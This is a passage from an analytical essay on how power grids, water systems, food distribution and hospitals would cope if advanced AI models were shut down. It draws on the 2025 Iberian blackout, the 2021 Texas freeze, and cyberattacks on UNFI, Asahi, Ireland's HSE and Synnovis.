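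The model has been compared mainly with evidence of declining skill. It fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries well, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but none of those countries later took the internet away. The modellers acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold or the failure to recover. The Norwegian trial casts doubt on one of those rates, 2 percent a week for colonoscopy, which comes from the Polish study.

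### Producing less while people relearn

After a shutdown, people may well have to both relearn the work and put up with lower output, because output can stay low until they have relearned it. The Finnish accountants kept serving clients while they relearned how to do their work. They were slower and made mistakes, and the disruption lasted as long as the learning did. The defender of the lockdown reply may be right that such people need not relearn the work before the shutdown, but that doesn't mean they never have to relearn it.

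The fall in output becomes permanent unless someone trains enough workers, finds a simpler way to do the job or builds an AI that people can trust. People might accept that in advertising, but a country that can barely keep its hospitals open has good reason to start training workers on the first day of the shutdown.

Training also reduces output while it lasts, because experienced operators have to stop work to teach. Suppose that ten operators keep a plant running at 70 percent of normal service, and that the minimum is 60 percent. If two of them teach, output falls to 56 percent, which is 4 percentage points below the minimum. Over a ten-week course, that shortfall adds up to about three days of normal service. A plant with three days of stocks could cover the shortfall. A plant without stocks could not release the teachers, and it would fall below the minimum anyway if two of the ten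 retired or fell ill.

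## Power and water

Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs cover only part of electricity demand, usually for a few hours, so power stations must generate the rest at the moment people use it. This leaves a buffer close to zero, and human-only output has to reach the minimum service as soon as the AI goes off. Waterworks have slightly more time because tanks and towers hold some treated water, but the pumps that fill them need electricity. If any function falls below its minimum on the first day, which would refute the lockdown reply, it is likely to be power or water.

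### How a grid stays in balance

The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency stays constant as long as supply equals demand, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. When a power station fails, the others have to carry its load, which slows them down. If they slow too much, protective devices disconnect them to prevent damage. Each disconnection deepens the shortage, so a small shortage can soon black out the whole grid.

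A simple formula gives the speed at which frequency starts to fall:

fall in hertz per second = f × L / (2H)

Here f is the normal frequency and L is the share of generation lost. H is the grid's inertia, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in its spinning machines could supply its full output. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's grid, says ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, recommends an inertia of 2 seconds. If an isolated European grid with that inertia lost a tenth of its generation, frequency would fall by 50 × 0.1 / 4, or 1.25 hertz per second. If nothing reacted, it would drop from 50 to 48 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

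No operator can respond that fast, so machines have to act first and people do the slower work. NERC's *BAL-003-1 Background Document* (2012) describes the earliest response, which comes from governors, devices that let more steam, water or gas into a turbine when it slows down. European rules require this response to begin within 2 seconds and be fully delivered within 30, according to Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*.

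| Time after a power station fails | What restores the balance | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 seconds | Momentum of the spinning machines | Physics |
| 2 to 30 seconds | Governors, and relays that cut off some customers if frequency falls too far | Devices at each site |
| Minutes | A central program that adjusts power stations | Ordinary software and network links |
| Roughly 15 minutes to hours | Operators who start other stations, buy power or order cuts | Trained people and telephones |
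| The next day | New forecasts and schedules | Planners, who increasingly use AI |

If all advanced AI models were shut down, the fastest grid controls would keep running, since they are older and much simpler than AI. If the shutdown also cut network links, operators would lose the central program too. They could telephone instructions to each power station, as their predecessors did before computers, but the grid would be harder to hold steady and they would need more power stations on standby. In either case, operators would not have to relearn how to balance a grid within two seconds, because people have never been able to do that themselves.

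### Rationing by planned cuts

When operators cannot raise supply, they can lower demand by disconnecting districts in turn, for a few hours each. Suppose a grid can supply 60 percent of normal demand, and hospitals, waterworks and other essential users need 20 percent. The remaining 40 percent has to serve customers who normally use 80 percent, so each of their districts can have power for half the day. People can live with that for a long time. But if operators do nothing, even a shortage of a few percent can bring down the whole grid. Skill at rationing may therefore matter more after a shutdown than skill at running the grid efficiently.

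The Texas power grid nearly collapsed in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and raised demand for heating. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but power stations kept failing. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds (S&P Global, 2021). After nine minutes below that level, more generators would have disconnected, and the whole system might have shut down. ERCOT eventually ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts, the largest manually controlled cuts in US history, according to *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* by FERC, the federal energy regulator.

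The cuts saved the grid, but many districts stayed dark for days because utilities had too few remaining circuits to rotate the outages. Texas later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold. The cuts also stopped some of the sites that produced and processed gas for power stations. ERCOT had not expected this, and many of the sites were not marked as critical, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, published by MMUA, an association of Minnesota utilities. A grid with an output of 0.6 can therefore fail its customers even when the minimum is 0.5, if operators do not know which circuits feed the essential users. Utilities can list those circuits before a shutdown, which takes much less time than training an operator.

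### Restarting after a total blackout

If a grid collapses, operators have to restart it in stages, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few stations, usually hydroelectric or gas-fired, can make a "black start", using batteries or a diesel generator instead of grid power. Operators connect such a station to a line and add customers in small blocks, since a large block could stall it. Its power then starts the next station. This creates several separate "islands", which operators join once their frequencies and voltages match. The work goes faster if a neighbouring country still has power, because its much larger grid can hold the frequency steady.

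Spain and Portugal had to do all this on 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, when a site in Granada stopped delivering 355 megawatts. Voltage in Spain was rising, and more wind and solar plants disconnected because it was too high, which raised it further. The whole Iberian system had collapsed by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss.

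Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that they connected by hand. They had connected about 58 percent of the available capacity by 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest. Relays cut off customers automatically, but this defence is meant for falling frequency and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

People were too slow here, but doing better did not require advanced AI. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists electronic devices that control voltage automatically, and ENTSO-E (2026) says the remedies its panel recommends are already technically available. A utility that wants to prepare for losing AI can install more of this simpler automation instead of training people to match its speed.

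The restart took most of a day. The times below are Spanish and come mainly from the chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published soon afterwards.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A line from France brings power to Spain |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco is live |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations succeed after failed attempts |
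| 18:36 | Spain and Portugal reconnect their first line |
| About 23:00 | Spain meets 51 percent of demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Spain finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| 07:00 | Spain meets 99.95 percent of demand |

Linnert and colleagues report that France sent up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900. Spanish gas-fired stations raised their output from about 5,000 megawatts before the blackout to 12,000. The four nuclear reactors in operation at the time shut down safely, with emergency generators powering their cooling systems, and contributed nothing to the restart.

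The people who restored power had training, prepared plans, working computers and neighbouring grids that still had power, yet Portugal needed several attempts. Staff who had always left such decisions to an AI would probably take longer. However, total blackouts are so rare that most of today's operators have never restarted a grid either. They learn how in drills and simulators, which a utility can keep using after it adopts AI. The skill of restarting a grid may therefore be easier to preserve than skills that people learn only through everyday work.

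Taking longer to restart the grid could also make the job harder. Substations use batteries to work their switches and protective devices while the grid is down, and these typically last between several hours and a day. Mobile phone masts often have less backup power. If inexperienced crews took 32 hours instead of 16, operators could lose remote control of many substations, and the crews might be unable to telephone each other. They would then have to carry generators from site to site. A utility can install more battery capacity for far less than a second day without power would cost.

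### Deaths and costs of the Iberian blackout

Officials in Spain and Portugal confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 blackout. Four were due to causes such as carbon monoxide from generators and fires from candles, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026). The paper also estimates how many people would have died without the blackout, based on deaths since 2010 and on temperature, holidays and the pandemic. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, a rise of 2.4 percent, although the true figure could plausibly be from 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the excess deaths. Portugal had no clear excess.

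Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, and its range includes zero. Some who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. The weather was also mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that found accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and other deaths by 25 percent in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. So a total blackout can start killing people within a day or two, but the Iberian figures cannot show how many would die if a rationed grid supplied 60 percent of demand for months.

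The blackout looks minor in the economic statistics. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* found that household spending fell by 34 percent that day, and that people made more than half of the missing purchases over the next two days. It put the loss at less than €400 million, but assumed that investment, exports and public services were unaffected. The Spanish government included lost industrial production and estimated a loss of up to €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The business lobby CEOE estimated €1.6 billion, which is only 0.1 percent of a year's GDP.

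CEOE also warned that oil refineries could need a week or more to resume full operations, and said some industrial ovens had been damaged, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A furnace that cools with material inside it can need rebuilding, even if its operators still know how to run it. Planned power cuts do less damage because factories can shut down their equipment properly beforehand.

### Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand

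On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect lines, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers also erased computers, ruined some of the devices that linked substations to the control room and flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the outage.

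Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers themselves. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to the cybersecurity organisation SANS, although the control system was still infected. In late February, two months after the attack, the companies were still working under constraints.

This strongly supports premise 3 for a local network. An AI shutdown should be easier in one respect, because nobody would be opening breakers on purpose. Breakers stay in position when the control system goes off, and the analyst at SANS had seen many utilities temporarily lose such systems without any customer losing power. The danger builds more slowly, as lines fail or demand shifts and operators in the control room cannot see the changes. Crews would have time to reach the most important substations first.

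The case is less reassuring about the national grid, because the three companies only delivered power to local customers while other organisations kept generating it and balancing the system. SANS also cautioned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks in this way.

For staff who had never worked manually, the hard part would be knowing which breaker to close and when. Closing one onto a damaged line can start a fire, and closing one onto a line under repair can kill the people working on it. A beginner could turn the switch after an hour's instruction if someone who knew the network gave the orders, so a utility could manage with a few experienced controllers and many assistants. But if it had removed the manual switches to save money, even experienced staff could do little.

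The number of crews also matters. Suppose a company has 600 substations and 50 crews, and each visit takes an hour including travel. The crews would need 12 hours to visit every substation once, and they could not watch all of them afterwards. After a long shutdown, the company would have to simplify its network to reduce switching, or hire people to stay at the busiest sites.

### Water and sewage

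A typical waterworks takes water from a river, reservoir or well and adds a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together. The clumps settle, filters remove most of what remains, and chlorine or another disinfectant kills germs. Pumps then lift the water to tanks or towers, and gravity carries it to homes. Sewage mostly flows downhill too, but pumping stations lift it wherever the pipes get too deep. If those stations stop, their pits can fill within hours and overflow into rivers or basements. During the 2003 blackout, New York City released hundreds of millions of gallons of untreated sewage.

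Many towns store between half a day's and two days' worth of treated water. If people who normally use 100 litres a day each cut back to a minimum of 15, one day's storage could in theory last 1 / 0.15, or nearly seven days. If leaks take another 20 percent of normal supply, it lasts 1 / 0.35, or just under three days. Both figures assume that every household cuts its use by 85 percent at once. The first public announcement therefore matters as much as the size of the tanks, because the tanks will be empty after a day if people carry on as usual, and sooner if everyone fills the bath to store water.

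Low pressure is also dangerous, because dirty water can enter the pipes through cracks. In a 2014 review of earlier studies, Ercumen, Gruber and Colford found that people were about three times as likely to get a stomach illness after a temporary loss of water, though the estimate ranged from about 1.5 to 7 times. A water company therefore has to stop well before its tanks are empty or warn people to boil their water afterwards.

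Stored treatment chemicals usually last longer than stored water. A design standard used by several US states and Ontario calls for enough space to store 30 days' supply, although the tanks may be only partly full. If a shutdown disrupted chemical factories or deliveries, the water might therefore stay safe for two or three weeks before the chlorine ran out. Officials would have time to find another supplier only if somebody noticed the problem during the first week.

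Operators can run a waterworks without a computer, but they need several kinds of knowledge. They mix samples of raw water with different doses of chemical to see which dose clears the water best, and repeat this when rain muddies the river. They test for chlorine with a portable kit, clean the filters before they clog, watch the level in each tank, and start and stop pumps in an order that does not burst the pipes. In November 2023, hackers disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff ran the station manually.

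Staffing every site would be harder. Keeping one operator at a site day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time jobs. A company that had run 100 small works by remote control, without permanent staff, would need around 450 trained people to do this at all of them. It could instead close the smallest works or send staff on rounds, but it would then supply less water and do fewer tests.

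In May 2000, poor manual operation of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, contributed to an outbreak that killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill in a town of about 5,000. Heavy rain had washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well, and the water had too little chlorine to kill them. The two men in charge had worked for the utility since the 1970s, but they had little formal training and did not understand the danger. For years they had used too little chlorine and recorded false readings.

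The water flowed normally throughout the outbreak, so measuring only its volume would not have revealed a problem. A public inquiry found that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak. These monitors are simple and can sound an alarm or stop a pump without AI. A waterworks with inexperienced staff needs them more than one with experts, and has good reason to keep them running during an AI shutdown.

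### What AI does in these systems in 2026

Older automation still handles nearly all the minute-to-minute control of power and water, but AI is taking over more of the decisions around it. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid. They expect it to gradually displace human workers and leave fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They also warn that the failure of an AI-enabled control system could leave a water utility's customers without water. Their warning is about future reliance on AI, so it does not show that a shutdown today would have this effect.

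In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into direct control of physical equipment. Some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee asks whether operators could run their plants manually or with older systems if they suddenly lost their AI, for example because a supplier went bankrupt. Lee, who also worked on the SANS report about Ukraine, heads a company that sells security monitoring for industrial plants, which gives him a commercial interest in the warning. His question is still a good one, and operators can answer it by trying to run their plants without AI.

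| Kind of system | Examples | If all advanced models go off |
|---|---|---|
| Older automation | Governors, protective relays, pump controllers, chlorine alarms | It keeps running |
| AI that forecasts or advises | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, leak detection, suggested pump schedules | People use older methods and allow more margin for error |
| AI that controls equipment | Charging of grid batteries, adjustment of solar farms or chemical doses | Equipment stops or keeps its last settings, unless a fallback takes over |

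Losing a forecast is usually expensive rather than deadly. Suppose demand is 30,000 megawatts and the typical forecasting error rises from 2 to 4 percent when planners go back to an older method. They then need about 1,200 megawatts of spare capacity instead of 600. If they have idle gas-fired stations, they will spend more on fuel. If every station is already running, they will have to plan more power cuts. Many of these forecasts also come from small, specialised models that a government could safely leave on when it switched off the most advanced ones.

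Losing direct control is more serious. A battery that stops charging for a day does little harm if other plants can cover for it, but hundreds stopping together could be equivalent to losing a large power station. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in other countries advised operators who use AI in industrial control to keep human oversight and build in failsafes. A utility that follows this advice will have a simpler controller ready, but if it ignores the advice, its staff could have neither the skill nor the equipment to take over.

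The shutdown could itself destabilise the grid, because data centres use so much electricity. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies, and demand on the grid dropped by about 1,500 megawatts almost at once. Voltage rose, and operators had to bring it down. Switching off all of a country's AI data centres in the same minute could cause a much larger disturbance, of the kind that Spain's grid failed to absorb. If the danger from the AI allows time, governments should warn grid operators first and switch the sites off in stages. Afterwards the grid would have more power for everyone else, making rationing less likely.

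### How failures spread

A waterworks can deliver only as much as its scarcest input allows, whether that is staff, power or chemicals, just like an industry in the model of the British economy during the pandemic. Suppose that inexperienced staff can run a waterworks at 50 percent of its normal output and that the minimum is 30 percent. Staffing alone would not push output below the minimum. But if the grid can supply only 20 percent of normal power and shares it equally among all users, water output falls to 20 percent, and more training at the waterworks would not help. Giving the waterworks priority would solve this and take little power from other users, because water and sewage systems use only about 2 percent of American electricity. In Texas in 2021, frozen pipes and power cuts together left more than 14 million people under notices to boil their water.

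Power stations need other services in return. Many use water for cooling, and gas-fired ones need gas from pipelines whose compressors may run on electricity. Let k be the further power lost, through such links, for each megawatt lost. If the first loss is X, the total is:

X + kX + k²X + … = X / (1 − k)

If each megawatt lost causes a further loss of 0.2 megawatts (k = 0.2), an initial loss of 10,000 megawatts grows to 12,500. With k at 0.5, it grows to 20,000. If k reaches 1, the losses keep growing until operators interrupt the cycle, for instance by putting gas compressors on protected circuits. Nobody knows the value of k for Texas, because so many gas sites had not been marked as critical.

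Telephones and the Internet depend on power and help to restore it. Mobile masts run out of battery within hours, while repair crews still need them. A power failure can also disrupt services in places that still have electricity. CaixaBank Research found that online spending fell in Spanish territory outside the mainland during the blackout, probably because the servers were on the mainland. Hospitals have generators, but they still need water and deliveries of fuel. If a ministry asked each industry whether it could cope without AI, each would answer on the unstated assumption that the others were still working.

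Official lists of critical functions reflect these links to different degrees. CISA's National Critical Functions, first published in 2019, is a list of 55 functions in four groups called connect, distribute, manage and supply. It includes generating electricity, supplying water, holding elections and providing insurance, and does not rank them. FEMA, the US disaster agency, has a shorter list of "community lifelines" that responders try to stabilise first. It begins with safety and security and includes energy, communications, water systems, health care, and a single lifeline for food, drinking water and shelter.

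A 2013 presidential directive came closer to a ranking by calling energy and communications uniquely critical, because every other sector relies on them. By the same reasoning, a government with few experienced operators should send them to the grid before the waterworks, even though people can live much longer without electricity than without water. A waterworks can run on generators for a few days while crews restore the grid, but a generator cannot replace a grid's control room.

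## Food and medicine

Power stations have to match demand within seconds, and a town's water tanks last a day or two. Food and medicine usually allow more time, but the amount varies. A country can have a year's grain in its silos but only a few days' bread in its shops. A hospital can postpone a hip replacement for months, but it has minutes to find blood for someone who is bleeding to death. Each stage of the food supply and each kind of treatment must therefore be assessed separately.

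### Grain stocks and the farming year

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) estimated how long the United States could live on stored food if every crop died at once and nothing grew afterwards. Stocks are lowest in September, just before farmers harvest most of the maize and soya, which provide almost 78 percent of the country's crop calories. The food would last 21 to 22 months if the crops died in September, and almost 70 months if they died in December, after the harvest. Richards assumed that people would eat 2,100 kilocalories a day on average, waste much less than they do now, and eat the crops that normally go to livestock and biofuel.

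Most of the September stock is crops, which would last 617 days, allowing for some waste and spoilage. Stored meat, dairy products and eggs would add 24 days, and slaughtering the livestock another 44. Most other large countries store much less food per person. A country that imports its grain also needs working ports and exporters willing to sell.

Farmers who lost the AI that told them when to sow, spray and irrigate could go back to older rules of thumb. They would make some mistakes, and relearning would take seasons rather than weeks, because a farmer who misjudges the spring sowing can't try again until the next spring. A shutdown that left tractors, seed and fertiliser in place should not cause even one complete harvest failure. In the US, the September stock would cover one such failure and fall about three months short of covering two.

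Livestock are the exception. Chickens in a closed shed can die of heat within hours if the fans stop, and dairy cows need milking every day. A thermostat can run the fans without AI, but a farm with hundreds of cows and robotic milking machines may not have enough people to milk them by hand.

### Harvests without industry

An extreme bound on the loss of farm output comes from a 2024 study in *Global Challenges*, in which Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure that left farmers without electricity, fuel, fertiliser or pesticides. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat fell by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once those supplies ran out, losses reached 35 to 48 percent. Some very intensively farmed regions lost up to 75 percent, while most African countries lost much less because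 their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

Richards examines the opposite disaster, in which the plants die and industry survives. The US might then be able to feed itself on bacteria grown on natural gas, if builders finished the factories before food stocks ran out. An AI shutdown could be much less severe than either disaster. Plants would keep growing, and refineries and fertiliser works could keep running on their ordinary control systems, though probably less efficiently. Even if harvests supplied only half of what Americans needed, 21 months of food stocks would last 42 months.

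The Moersdorf figures are relevant if the shutdown also disables the power grid for months, as a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse might. They are a reason to avoid that kind of shutdown, but they are not evidence that people cannot farm without AI.

### Getting food to the shops

People in cities can't eat stored grain until someone mills, bakes and delivers it. For the first few weeks of a shutdown, the usable reserve is therefore the food in shops, warehouses and kitchens. Germany's civil protection office advises households to keep ten days of supplies, but many have less, and shops with accurate ordering software keep little in stock.

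| Step | What software does | What people can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts sales of each product in each shop | Repeat last week's order |
| Ordering | Sends orders to warehouses and suppliers | Telephone, or write them down |
| Picking | Tells warehouse staff where each product is | Search with a printed list |
| Routing | Plans each lorry's stops | Drive fixed rounds |
| Invoicing | Records what each shop owes | Keep paper receipts and settle later |

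In food distribution, AI contributes most to forecasting and routing, while ordinary software handles much of the rest. If only the advanced models were shut down, warehouse staff could still look up what was in stock. But they would send too much yoghurt to some shops and too little to others, and more food would spoil.

Richards's figures give a rough minimum for deliveries. People who eat 2,100 kilocalories a day and waste 33 percent of their food, the current American rate, need 3,134 kilocalories of groceries a day. If they waste only 13 percent, as Richards assumes they would in an emergency, they need 2,414. Deliveries could therefore fall by about 23 percent without anyone going hungry, provided that the right foods arrived and people shared them evenly. The minimum could be lower where people normally eat more than they need.

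### UNFI: three weeks of disruption

In June 2025 hackers broke into the computers of UNFI, a distributor that delivers groceries to more than 30,000 locations in North America and supplies Whole Foods supermarkets. The company noticed them on 5 June and had shut down its whole network by the following evening. Claims Journal (2025) reported that everything from ordering to picking and shipping stopped. Managers could not telephone staff to tell them to stay at home. Two days later some forklift drivers came back and prepared shipments with pen and paper. At a Whole Foods in Manhattan, the shelves for ice cream, white bread and yoghurt were empty.

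UNFI (2025) reports that the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving goods again by 13 June, partly by hand. DeLuca reports in *UNFI Sustains Up To $75M Loss From Cybersecurity Incident* that the main electronic ordering systems returned within ten days, and that manual work, spoilage and more expensive purchases cost an extra $20 million. The company had restored its core systems by 26 June, three weeks after it noticed the attack.

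UNFI did not say how far deliveries fell on the worst days, but we can estimate the total shortfall from its sales. *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* put lost sales at $350 million to $400 million and weekly sales a year earlier at about $582 million, so the loss was between four and five days of normal sales. If it all fell within those three weeks, deliveries averaged nearly 80 percent of normal, just above the rough minimum of 77 percent.

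UNFI got its computers back, so by the buffer test, a town that bought all its food from the company could have managed with five days of normal supplies in its shops and kitchens, if people had shared them. If deliveries had stayed at 50 percent, the town would have drawn about a quarter of a day's normal supplies from its buffer every day to stay at the minimum, and even a ten-day buffer would have run out after 37 days.

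UNFI's customers could also buy from other distributors, which is harder when several companies fail at once. Earlier in 2025, cyberattacks on British retailers left empty shelves at some Co-op grocery shops and stopped Marks & Spencer from taking online orders for more than six weeks, according to Fortune (2025).

### Asahi: two months of orders by hand

On 29 September 2025 a ransomware attack hit Asahi, which brews about 40 percent of Japan's beer and also makes soft drinks and food. Asahi disconnected about 300 sites from each other and shut down its data centre. BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper* reported that most of the company's 30 Japanese factories stopped production, although the attack had hit its order and shipping systems. ITPro's *Japan running super dry of its favourite beer as Asahi cyberattack continues* reported that an executive at a large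 retailer expected supermarkets to run out of Super Dry, the company's best-known beer, in two or three days and of Asahi's food products in about a week.

Asahi resumed shipments of Super Dry on 2 October, and staff took orders in person and by telephone and fax. In November Insurance Journal quoted a spokesperson as saying that shipments were at 10 percent of normal. That figure probably refers to the number of products. Best (2025) reports in *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* that the beer business was shipping about 10 percent of its product lines. According to Claims Journal's *Asahi's Cyber Woes See Rivals Tap Further into Japan Beer Market* (2025), a spokesperson said the available beers normally made up about 80 percent of sales.

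The next table compares revenue with the same period a year earlier. It combines Best's October figures with the quarterly ones in Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026).

| Business | October 2025 | October to December | Products handled in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | Over 90 percent | Low 80s | 107 |
| Soft drinks | About 60 percent | About 70 percent | 350 |
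| Food | Under 80 percent | About 90 percent | 944 |

The quarterly figures are the better guide for beer because customers placed a burst of orders when shipments resumed in October. Just Food reported that beer revenue then fell to the upper 70s in November.

Asahi kept most of its volume by cutting its range. Writing out an order by hand takes longer when it lists more products, but not when it asks for more of each one. Nobody had to relearn how to manage thousands of products by hand, which the staff may never have known how to do. A food company that lost its AI could likewise send every shop large amounts of bread, rice, beans and milk, and drop the rest. Asahi gave priority to infant formula and baby food, which is sensible because a baby who depends on formula can't eat something else.

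Some customers still got very little. One wholesaler told the BBC that he was receiving 10 to 20 percent of the normal amount, and small restaurants suspected that suppliers were favouring larger buyers. If staple foods were supplied this unevenly, some neighbourhoods could go hungry.

Electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December, after about nine weeks, and delivery times were back to normal by February. Meanwhile drinkers could buy other brands, and in October beer sales rose by as much as 19 percent at Kirin and 13 percent at Sapporo. Switching brands would have been harder if every brewer had lost its systems.

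### Payments, communications and transport

Deliveries can stop even when there is plenty of food, because suppliers must also be able to reach their customers, move the goods and expect payment. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline for five days, although the attackers had not reached the equipment that pumps the fuel. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Food lorries need fuel, so a government planning for an AI shutdown would have to reserve some for them.

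Payments may be easier to replace than they appear. A dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, and people kept paying each other with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques to accept. A supermarket that serves thousands of strangers would find that harder, but it could let people buy a fixed basket of food on credit if the government guaranteed the debt.

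Communication matters most in the first days, when everybody is changing plans. Asahi's staff could take orders by fax because the public telephone network still worked. If a shutdown cut that network, drivers would have to carry written orders back from each shop, and a mistake would take a whole delivery round to correct. Fixed deliveries would then work better, because shops would not need to order them.

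Transport is also where lost skills could matter most. Today's lorry drivers can manage without route-planning software, though they will waste fuel. A country that had moved most of its freight to self-driving lorries would immediately run short of drivers in a shutdown. Retired drivers might return within days, but new ones need weeks of training, and neither could drive a lorry without a steering wheel. Ports are similarly vulnerable. A cyberattack paralysed a container terminal in the Japanese city of Nagoya for three days, according to the BBC.

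### Time limits in medicine

In emergency care, people have no time to relearn lost skills. A patient in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, and delays of minutes to hours also matter greatly for patients with strokes or major injuries.

Patients who need continuing treatment have slightly more time. Someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within a day or two without insulin. People whose kidneys have failed usually have dialysis three times a week, and most die within a week or two if it stops altogether. In a disaster, doctors can temporarily cut this to two sessions a week, so clinics must still provide about two-thirds of their normal number. Each session also uses more than 100 litres of purified water, so a clinic needs a working water supply as well as nurses.

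Patients would run out of medicine at different times. If people collect 30 days' supply at a time and refill it only when it runs out, one in 30 needs a refill on any given day. After ten days without pharmacies, a third of them would have no medicine, even though the average patient started with about 15 days' supply. With 90-day supplies, a ninth would have run out. Larger prescriptions could therefore protect many people without anyone having to relearn a skill, but an insurer or a government would have to pay for the extra stock.

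Drug factories can stop for longer. In 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the European Union, its government asked drug companies to hold six weeks of extra stock. Supplies of some drugs are more fragile because few factories make them. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60 percent of US hospitals' intravenous fluids. Hospitals postponed operations and gave some patients drinks instead of drips, and regulators allowed imports. The factory restarted its first production line about five weeks later. Hospitals could stretch their stocks because many patients did not strictly need a drip, but insulin cannot be saved in this way.

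Drug makers also have to keep their products sterile and at the right strength. If a factory's staff had forgotten how to test a batch, it would be safer to stop production and use existing stocks until someone competent could do the testing.

Medical research allows the most time to relearn lost skills. If AI had been finding new treatments quickly, a shutdown would delay cures, and some people would die who might have lived. Over ten years, that loss could be enormous. But existing drugs would still work while researchers relearned older methods. An epidemic of a new disease would leave less time, because many people can die if a vaccine arrives months late.

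### Hospitals that lost their computers

Cyberattacks are the best evidence of what happens when a hospital suddenly loses its software. On 14 May 2021 ransomware hit the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. The HSE switched off all its systems, infected or not, much as a government might have to switch off harmless computers to stop a spreading AI. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, and many went back to pen and paper. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

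Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Hospitals could still take X-rays, but doctors could not compare them with older images or send them to colleagues elsewhere. The HSE had no prepared list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its technicians could not start with the most important ones.

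Within a week, the attackers released a key that unlocked the files. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications after a month, and took 130 days to restore 99 percent. Staff then had to type in what they had written on paper, and the HSE said it would never recover some of the data. Nobody can say how many patients the attack harmed, partly because hospitals were also cancelling appointments due to COVID-19.

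In June 2024 a cyberattack stopped much of the work at Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-hit hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death, to which a long wait for a blood test contributed.

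Hospitals could not match donors' blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most people. This ran down the national stock of type O, and the health service had to appeal for donors. A fallback can thus use up one reserve to protect another. If laboratories across the country had failed together, hospitals might have run out of type O within days.

The most careful estimates of deaths come from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to compare the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the same local market. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week, and nearby hospitals took in most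 of the patients who went elsewhere.

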